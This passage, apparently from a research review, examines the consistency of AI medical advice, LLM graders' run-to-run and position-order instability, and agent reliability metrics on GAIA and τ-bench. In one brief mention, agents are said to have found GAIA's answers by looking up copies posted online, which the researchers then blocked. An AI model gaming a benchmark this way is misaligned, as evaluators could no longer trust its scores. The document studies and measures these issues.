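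At temperature 1, the model's answers varied a great deal, but almost every one was less urgent than Harada's minimum. The disagreement would have shown a tester that something was wrong, although a vote among the answers would not have produced safe advice. At temperature 0, the tester would have lost most of that warning because the answers varied much less.

The audit probably exaggerates how badly GPT-4o-mini would advise a patient. Harada's prompts told the model to act as a layperson and avoid giving diagnoses or treatment advice. The possible actions included asking family and looking online, because ordinary people do those things. In a related study, Harada used similar personas to simulate how typical people respond to symptoms. The model may have been predicting what a person would do, rather than recommending what they should do. Harada also set the acceptable range of actions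 from published literature, without asking clinicians to judge each case. None of this affects the comparison between the two temperatures, because both used the same prompts and standard.

Studies of other small models have also found that consistent answers can be wrong. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, asked four medical models questions about children's hormone disorders ten times each at three temperatures, and found that high consistency did not indicate a correct answer. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, worded each question in five ways to test reproducibility. Among the four models trained to follow instructions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate on all three sets of questions. On one set,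 it scored 0.85 for consistency but was right only 33% of the time.

*ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system whose errors did not recur in every run. The system carries out a medical guideline step by step. In ten runs on each of 50 scenarios, it was right every time on 47 and sometimes right on the other three, so rerunning would have exposed every scenario on which it made mistakes. A version that read the same guideline as a whole was almost as stable (97.0% compared with 97.4%), but it was right every time on only 43 scenarios and wrong every time on one. The absence of repeated errors in the step-by-step version is encouraging, but 50 scenarios are too few to show that it never makes them.

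A tester cannot find an error that every run repeats just by adding more runs. Xiao and colleagues had reference answers that a panel of clinicians had settled before the chatbots responded. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the answer format and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong advice depended on it. Changing the conditions can expose an error without a reference answer, but only if the error depends on something the tester changes.

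### How doctors compare

Clinicians also disagree, and Shyr and colleagues point out that conclusions may reasonably differ by specialty. They argue that clinicians, unlike language models, can explain their reasoning and put the variation in context. That is a reason to treat the two kinds of inconsistency differently, but it does not show which is greater.

The figures for physicians in these studies measure agreement between people. The three physicians who set the correct triage levels for the ChatGPT Health test, using the relevant guidelines, had a kappa of 0.90. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, two physicians who independently rated the urgency of the chatbots' advice had a weighted kappa of 0.89. ChatGPT-5.5's weighted kappa for urgency between rounds was 0.86, but this is not directly comparable with the physicians' figure. The physicians rated the same text with a scoring guide,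 after practicing on 70 other answers, while the chatbot had to write new advice each time.

None of these studies tested the same physician twice on the same case, so they cannot show whether a chatbot's answers are less repeatable than a doctor's. A fair comparison would retest doctors, as the FBI retested fingerprint examiners, and give the chatbot the same patient descriptions and answer choices as the doctors.

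## Automated graders and the sources of their variation

In the study by Xiao and colleagues, physicians decided whether two pieces of chatbot advice would lead a patient to do the same thing. Physicians would take too long to compare thousands of answers this way, so evaluators often use an automated grader, a language model that scores or compares answers. Many published results about AI advice therefore depend on a second model, whose judgments may also change from run to run.

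A grader's inconsistency can look like inconsistency in the advice. Suppose a system gives identical advice every time, and a grader labels it "urgent" in 97% of runs and "not urgent" in the rest. The labels will differ in 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of pairs of runs, so the evaluator will report a flip rate of about 6% even though the advice never changed.

### Ten identical runs at temperature zero

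Evaluators usually try to prevent variation in an automated grader's verdicts by using one version of the grader and setting the temperature to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether those precautions are enough. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. Two runs on the same prompt gave different verdicts 6.4% of the time. All of the disagreements came from 10 prompts, where the rate was 32%.

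In the full study, four graders compared ten models' answers to 500 prompts with a fixed reference answer. Each grader judged the same 5,000 comparisons ten times.

| Grader | Flip rate | Comparisons that ever changed | Flip rate on those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 38% |

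The highest flip rate is about 40 times the lowest. Nearly all of that gap comes from how many comparisons each grader judged inconsistently, because the degree of inconsistency within those comparisons was about the same across graders.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Ayyagari did not turn off caching, in which a server returns a stored response instead of running the model again. Caching would make a grader look steadier than it is, and it may have affected some graders more than others. Haiku's result also depended on the task. In a second pilot, which compared two closely related models and used a different answer format, its flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the full study.

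A grader can rank models consistently even if its individual verdicts change from run to run. With Gemini as the grader, the same three models ranked highest in all ten runs, because changes in individual verdicts mostly canceled out over 500 prompts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Even a grader that ranks models consistently may be too unreliable to approve or reject a single piece of medical advice, because errors can't average out in a single verdict.

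Changing the grader affected the rankings more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, mostly because the expected winner is newer or its maker sells it as the stronger model. With Gemini as the grader, the expected model ranked higher in all ten runs for 12 of the 15 pairs, but only 8 pairs had that result in every run of every grader that judged them.

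### Dividing the variation in essay scores

When graders give numerical scores, evaluators can measure how much of the variation comes from each source. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variance of scores into parts called variance components and uses them to predict how consistent scores would be under other grading designs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam. The essays answered eight questions, and twelve graders scored each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, at a temperature of 0.7.

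The method treats each score as a sum. In an invented example, the average score is 500, and a good essay earns 80 points more. A strict grader takes off 60 points but is less harsh on this essay than on others, which adds 20. Random variation on this run lowers the score by 10, so the result is 500 + 80 − 60 + 20 − 10 = 530. Each variance component measures how much one of these adjustments varies across the study.

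Because every grader scored every essay, the components can be separated in steps:

- **Run:** Compare the three scores that one grader gave one essay. Averaged over all graders and essays, their variance is 1,877, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 43 points.
- **Grader's view of particular essays:** Average the three runs, then remove each essay's overall level and each grader's usual level on that question. The remaining variance is about 4,097. Some of it is run variation that averaging three runs did not remove, 1,877 / 3 = 626. Subtracting that leaves 3,471.
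- **Grader:** Compare the graders' averages over all the essays. After similar corrections, the variance is 4,048, or a standard deviation of 64 points. This is the difference between strict and lenient graders.
- **Essay:** Average over graders and runs, then compare essays that answered the same question. After correction, the variance is 13,716.

The same approach gives two small components for the essay questions.

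| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Grader | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader's view of particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Grader's view of particular questions | 245 | 1.0% |

The choice of grader mattered much more than the run. The two grader components, one for essays and one for overall strictness, together account for 31% of the variance, four times the run's share.

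The table has no component for the wording of the grading instructions, which Sunkavalli tested separately. With reworded instructions in Portuguese, the graders stayed in nearly the same order from most lenient to strictest (a rank correlation of 0.89). In a parallel test on English essays, their order changed much more (0.56). A researcher who wanted to include wording in the table would have every grader score every essay under several versions of the instructions.

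### Predicting the effect of more runs

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. For one grader, the other source is the run, and averaging k runs divides the run variance by k:

consistency of a k-run average = case variance / (case variance + run variance / k)

With k = 1, this is the intraclass correlation for a single score. The essay components give 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for an average of three. Sunkavalli did the calculation separately for each grader. Nine of the 12 graders reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two runs.

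That formula predicts whether the same grader would give similar scores again. Predicting whether a different grader would give similar scores requires adding the grader components to the denominator. Using more graders, rather than more runs, shrinks those components.

| Scores averaged | Consistency if the same graders repeat the scoring | Consistency if different graders do |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one run | 0.88 | 0.59 |
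| One grader, three runs | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| One grader, ten runs | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Three graders, one run each | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Even an unlimited number of runs would raise the 0.59 to only 0.64. Three runs by three different graders improve reproducibility far more than ten runs by one grader.

An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the cases differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because Yagubyan chose good answers of similar quality, which averaged more than 9 out of 10. The scores typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs. If the answers' quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same variation between runs would have given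 an intraclass correlation of 2² / (2² + 0.6²) = 0.92. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a grader's intraclass correlation from a test on varied answers to answers of similar quality.

Much of the run component also came from the temperature, which the evaluator chose. Sunkavalli reran some essays at temperature zero and found that the temperature of 0.7 had caused between 38% and 100% of each grader's run variation. One grader became fully repeatable at zero. But no grader's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so lowering the temperature made the graders more consistent without making strict ones more lenient.

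### Consistent scores on different scales

Llama 3.3, the most lenient grader, scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. Correlation with human scores, a common check, would not have revealed this gap because it does not depend on how high or low a grader's scores are overall. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

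Such differences matter when a score has a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected Nova Lite's scores using 100 essays with human scores. Wrongful failures fell to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. Averaging more runs could not have corrected the scores, because it would only have measured Nova Lite's strictness more precisely.

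The human scores for these essays are a weak reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset does not identify the scorers. The English essays are better for comparison because two trained people scored each one. Those two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient automated graders differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. The gap should be wider among 11 graders than between two people, but after adjusting for this, the automated graders still varied in strictness about 8 to 15 times as much as the human scorers.

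A new version of a grader can also shift the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched versions between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students wrote equally well. Scoring 20 of these essays with both versions would usually have been enough to detect a change of that size.

Sunkavalli used models hosted on one cloud platform and could not tell how much of each change came from the model and how much from the servers. The same problem arises when several companies offer the same open-weight model, because they may run it with different software or store its numbers with less precision. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, kept such differences out of a fact-checking study by assigning each open-weight model to one provider and turning off automatic switching between providers. This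 keeps conditions constant, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the provider affects the answers has to send the same cases to more than one.

### A repeatable grader that depends on the order

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters or runs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two raters and unordered categories, it is almost the same as kappa. With numerical scores, it can also give less weight to a one-point difference than to a five-point difference, usually by squaring the differences.

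Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used alpha to measure how consistently graders repeated their own verdicts. They had 17 graders compare pairs of answers three to five times at temperature zero, with caching turned off. They also showed each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of general questions, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest alpha, 0.992, but it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

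The problem was worse on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively better. The last column shows how well each grader's verdicts matched the correct ones.

| Grader on JudgeBench | Retest alpha | Verdicts changed by swapping | Kappa with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
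| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.61 |

Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally repeatable, but Qwen's verdict changed with the order of the answers in more than a third of cases. An evaluator who chose graders by retest alpha alone would have ranked Qwen above GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 was much more accurate.

Rerunning the same prompt cannot reveal this fault, because the order of the answers stays the same. In Ayyagari's full study, the reference answer always came first, so any preference for the first or second position would have gone unnoticed. Norman and colleagues recommend testing both orders before relying on a high retest score. They turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so graders that reason at length may be more or less sensitive to order than these results suggest.

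### When a majority vote helps

Evaluators often run a grader several times and take the most common verdict. To measure how many runs are needed, Yagubyan had two graders compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 86.4% of the runs gave the most common verdict. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Comparisons | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
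|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | More than 50 |

The average of 11 runs is more than the stable comparisons need but far too few for the unstable ones. If a grader picks one answer in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will pick that answer only about 75% of the time, and raising this to 95% takes about 65 runs. When a comparison is this unstable, reporting the 60–40 split is more informative than reporting a winner.

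Lowering the temperature reduced the need for voting but did not remove it. At a temperature of zero, average stability rose to 97.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 92.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's runs still split evenly on one comparison.

The figures do not isolate run variation, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may have caused some of the changes. Shuffling is still useful to an evaluator, because a vote over both orders can cancel a preference for one position, while a vote over many runs in the same order would preserve it.

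A vote over 11 runs is likely to match the grader's own usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. It could also change with the wording of the instructions or the choice of grader. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests. The two graders' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 comparisons.

Using several different models as graders can help if they make different mistakes. If three graders each make independent errors on 20% of cases, their majority will be wrong on about 10%. If they are all wrong on the same cases, the majority will still be wrong on 20%.

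Xu's fact-checking study gives an example of an error that majority voting did not correct. A panel of three models labeled 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples, but the majority still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of the claims (18.7%). One of these claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

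Xu points out that a majority vote reinforces any bias the models share. The study did not repeat its runs, so it cannot show how stable these errors were. This kind of error is still relevant to graders of legal and medical advice, which would need to recognize when an answer correctly describes a question as unsettled.

### Models and Thai bar examiners

Human graders disagree too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council with three leading LLMs. All six scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, using the same official grading rules and model answers.

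The published scores show how alpha works. When two examiners scored the same answer, the average squared difference between their scores was 5.97. The average squared difference across all pairs of the examiners' 45 scores, whichever answers they belonged to, was 9.31. The examiners' alpha is therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31 = 0.36. The corresponding figures for the models are 1.17 and 4.98, which give an alpha of 0.77.

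Three answers account for 72% of the examiners' squared differences, which makes the models look much more consistent by comparison. Each reached the right conclusion about a company's liability without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules do not specify how serious such an omission is. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable and scored the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them 6 to 8 and the models gave them 5.5 to 7. On the ten answers to the other two exam questions, the examiners and the models were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group.

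The researchers then had 23 more models score the same answers. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers average scores close to those of the more lenient examiners, and three gave averages between the lenient scores and Examiner A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near Examiner A's scores, with an average of 2.3, and it did not do so consistently. The models' high agreement therefore reflects a shared view on a point that the rules leave open. Someone who read only their scores would not learn that a qualified examiner might fail these answers.

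Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that choosing a grader by how well it matches the examiners' average would tend to produce the same result, because that average favors the majority view. Keeping the examiners' separate scores would at least show which answers they disagreed on.

With only 15 answers, the examiners' alpha is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. The researchers chose not to have the examiners agree on a common standard beforehand, though such an agreement might have settled the disputed point. Each examiner scored each answer only once, so it is unclear whether Examiner A would be equally strict a second time.

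## Agents that repeat a task

An AI agent may search the web, run calculations and change records before it returns an answer or a grade. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

Each extra step in a task is another chance for two attempts to diverge. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time. A different search term early on can lead to a different web page, and so to a different plan. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three sources of variation between attempts: randomness in the model's output and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan.

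Inconsistency also does more harm when the system acts. A client who gets doubtful advice can ask again before following it, but an agent may already have sent the money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that, under the same policy, approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but not if it works alone.

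### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarize repeated attempts in two ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time gives these results:

| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
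|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 43% |

pass@k is useful when someone can recognize a successful attempt and discard the rest, as a programmer can by running tests on the code. A person asking for tax advice usually can't do that. For advice, and for an agent that handles the same request from many customers, pass^k is the more relevant measure.

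Agents with the same average accuracy can have different pass^k scores. The 43% pass^8 is for an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also has an average accuracy of 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Evaluators have to repeat each task to tell these agents apart.

### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA's questions may require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one correct answer. They used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. They used only 26 of its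 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models had no such setting and kept their defaults. Sampling may therefore explain more of the variation in some models than in others. GAIA agents also used the live web, where pages and search results can change between attempts, so some of their inconsistency may be a failure of reproducibility rather than repeatability.

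For the final version, the researchers blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results. One was looking up copies of the answers posted online. An agent that did this every time would seem both accurate and consistent.

### The outcome-consistency score

For each task, the researchers calculated p̂, the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Their outcome-consistency score is the average of this quantity over all tasks:

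(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two, as in the refund example. Princeton's GAIA results range from 0.58 to 0.84.

An agent that fails a task all five times scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds all five times, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 79.2% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 12.9% of the time, but both scored 0.84.

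The score also ignores differences among wrong answers. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a GAIA question scores 1 because it failed all five times, even though its answers were inconsistent.

An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula. It divided the variance of the five outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But the formula applied a small-sample correction to the variance of the outcomes, which made it 5/4 as large. Whenever the outcomes differed at all, the ratio was therefore 1.25 and the score −0.25, which the formula then raised to 0. A task with four successes out of five scored 0, the same as a task with three.

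The researchers arrived at the present formula by removing the small-sample correction after four readers pointed out the mistake. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. *New Paper*, their newsletter post on the first version, reported scores from 30% to 75%. The new formula gives partial credit for split outcomes, so the higher scores in the final version are not evidence that agents became more consistent.

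### The bias from using five runs

The corrected score still makes agents look more consistent than they are. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a task succeeds. Its true score is 0, but five attempts cannot split evenly:

| Split of five attempts | Probability | Score | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 0.36 | 0.1125 |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 0.04 | 0.0250 |

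The contributions add up to 0.2. In general, with K attempts per task:

average measured score = true score + (1 − true score) / K

The same coin-toss task would score 0.5 on average with two runs and 0.05 with 20, so scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable. The researchers say they want to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate a wider population. The score is a fair description of five past runs, but a user needs to know what the agent is likely to do on the next one.

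With five attempts, the formula (5 × measured score − 1) / 4 corrects the bias and lowers the GAIA range from 0.58–0.84 to about 0.48–0.80. The true score equals 1 minus twice the flip rate, if the flip rate counts only changes between success and failure. A corrected score of 0.80 therefore means that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes 10% of the time.

Exactly one attempt succeeds in each of those pairs. The chance that both attempts succeed is therefore the accuracy minus half the flip rate, and the chance that at least one succeeds is the accuracy plus half the flip rate. The GAIA results and Princeton's pages for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 on τ-bench imply these figures:

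| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Measured score | Flip rate | Both of two succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 13% | 0.84 | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79% | 0.84 | 10% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 63% | 0.60 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60% | 0.80 | 13% | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 80% | 0.83 | 11% | 74% | 85% |

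The difference between the two models that scored 0.84 is now visible. GPT-5.5 is also much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behavior easier, while GAIA's open-ended questions give agents more ways to fail.

### The same actions in a different order

The researchers also compared the steps that agents took. One score measures how similar two attempts are in their mix of actions, such as the shares of searches and calculations. Another compares the full sequences of actions. To calculate it, the researchers counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1.

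Suppose one attempt consists of search, read, search, calculate, and another consists of search, search, read, calculate. Both contain the same mix of actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps, so the sequence score is 0.5.

Agents scored higher for repeating the same mix of actions than for repeating the same sequence. On Princeton's page for Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for the mix and 0.61 for the sequence on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 for the mix and 0.82 for the sequence on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar kinds of actions but vary the order, and they call for more stable planning.

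Order may not explain the whole gap, though. If one attempt searches, reads and calculates, and another does each step twice before moving on, the mix and order of steps are the same, but the sequence score is only 0.5. GAIA agents' use of time and computing also varied widely between attempts, which suggests that some attempts were longer. The two scores use different scales, so the size of the gap has no direct meaning.

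An agent's work is harder to audit or reverse when its sequence of actions changes between runs, even if the result is right. But the change can be harmless or useful, such as when an agent works around a broken website. The researchers accept this and suggest leaving the action scores out of the total where flexibility matters more.

### Slow gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall reliability score, the average of three parts:

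- **Consistency** covers outcomes, actions, and the use of time and computing.
- **Predictability** measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness** measures how much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Their main finding is that overall reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen steadily. The oldest and newest of the 15 models illustrate the pattern, averaged over both benchmarks:

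| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.16. This comparison slightly understates the gain in reliability, which started at 0.69 and could have risen by at most 0.31. But about four-fifths of the reliability gain came from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it could raise that score just by getting more tasks right. Consistency, the part of reliability closest to repeatability, rose by only 0.05.

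A single total hides these differences. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for standard test records for deployed agents, adopts many of the Princeton measures but keeps them separate.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, so the finding may not hold for newer models.

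On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was 19 points more accurate than GPT-5.2, but its outcome-consistency score was only 0.03 higher. That difference could easily be noise, because with 26 tasks, the score rises by 0.04 when a single task goes from a 3–2 split to five identical outcomes. The probability that two attempts both succeed rose from 54% to 74%, which is a large improvement for a customer. The consistency score doesn't reflect this improvement because it stays the same when consistent failures become consistent successes.

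The same property also complicates the finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But a weak model can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time, as Claude 3 Haiku did on GAIA. On τ-bench, Princeton reports an outcome consistency score of 0.76 for the same model, with 20.5% accuracy.

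Agents handled broken tools better than new wording. The researchers reworded each task in five ways and divided the agent's accuracy on the new versions by its original accuracy, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. On GAIA, the ratios ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Even a ratio of 1.00 does not show that wording had no effect, because an agent could fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail without changing its accuracy.

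### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that developers could just make models more capable and stop measuring reliability separately, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

The researchers agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but say that current models are far from that level on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so a developer can find those tasks and hand them to a person, while the other may fail on different tasks each time.

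Their results support the reply. Four models answered between 31% and 34% of GAIA's questions correctly, but their outcome-consistency scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. Corrected for the five runs, the lowest and highest scores imply flip rates of about 26% and 17%.

The objection does become stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its average flip rate between success and failure cannot exceed 2a(1 − a). The limit is 32% at 80% accuracy but only 2% at 99%. On tasks with a checkable answer, such as updating a booking, a very capable agent would therefore rarely be inconsistent.

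Much legal, medical and financial advice has no agreed correct answer. Experienced judges had disagreed on the appeals-court questions, so there is no agreed standard by which a model could score 100% on them, and a more capable model would not necessarily choose the same side every time. Evaluators would still have to measure repeatability directly for advice of this kind.

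## Showing users how stable an answer is

Evaluators can run a question many times, but a person seeking advice usually sees one answer and isn't told how much answers vary between runs. A service could give that person a general warning, several answers side by side, a count such as "8 of 10 runs agreed", or a referral to a human when runs disagree. Researchers have tested parts of these ideas on users, mostly with factual questions and prediction tasks rather than real advice.

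### General warnings

The European Patent Office (EPO) warns users of its legal assistant that the same prompt can produce different answers. The EPO's *Why don’t I get the same answer to the same prompt* explains that language models use statistical methods rather than fixed rules, so their responses are "not entirely predictable". The warning is true and takes almost no effort to provide, but it is the same for every question, so a patent applicant cannot learn from it whether the assistant would give the same answer every time or contradict itself in half of all runs.

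General information about language models may help mainly when people can also see an inconsistency, which they can't if they see only a single, coherent answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched different videos about language models before answering questions with a model's help. The videos had little effect on overall reliance on the model. But participants relied less on inconsistent responses, and a video that presented models as machines reduced that reliance further.

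### Several answers side by side

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one to three AI-generated passages, and then took a short comprehension test. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany.

Contradictory passages lowered participants' ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. But after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of correct passages, contradictions raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The benefit was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

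The researchers also counted how many people abandoned their first answer for the one that all or most of the passages gave. Combining their groups gives these results:

| Passages | People who had first answered differently | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 38 | 36 (95%) |
| All wrong | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| Two of three correct | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| Two of three wrong | 16 | 11 (69%) |

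Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI but did not help them judge when they should follow it. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and read only wrong passages, 18 gave it up. The numbers are small, and because the question was part of a comprehension test, some participants may have reported what they had read rather than what they believed.

Several participants explained how they chose between contradictory passages. One picked the more logical passage, another picked the more fluent one, and a third chose the one that fitted what they already knew.

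Side-by-side answers also take time to compare. Lee and colleagues examined 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses and found that the most common difference was only in phrasing. A client would often have to read two long answers to discover that they gave the same advice.

### A count of agreeing answers

A count saves the reader that work. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the closest test of this idea. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but the advisers erred on different ones.

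With three advisers, a split changed how people responded to both good and bad advice:

| Task | Adopted correct advice, all three agreed | Adopted correct advice, 2–1 split | Resisted wrong advice, all three agreed | Resisted wrong advice, 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

The first two columns cover people whose own prediction was wrong, and the last two cover people whose prediction was right. When all three advisers made the same mistake about someone's income, people who had been right kept their answer only about a fifth of the time.

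Advice from five advisers improved accuracy on all three tasks when they split 4–1, but on none when they split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. It may be partly unavoidable, because a nearly even split gives people little reason to prefer either answer. Participants' confidence also fell after a 3–2 split on two of the tasks, which is a sensible response to a close question.

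The advisers in the experiment were small statistical models, each with a written explanation, and participants had to keep track of the split themselves. The experiment did not test showing a count of repeated runs, such as "8 of 10", which might affect people more or less than five separate explanations.

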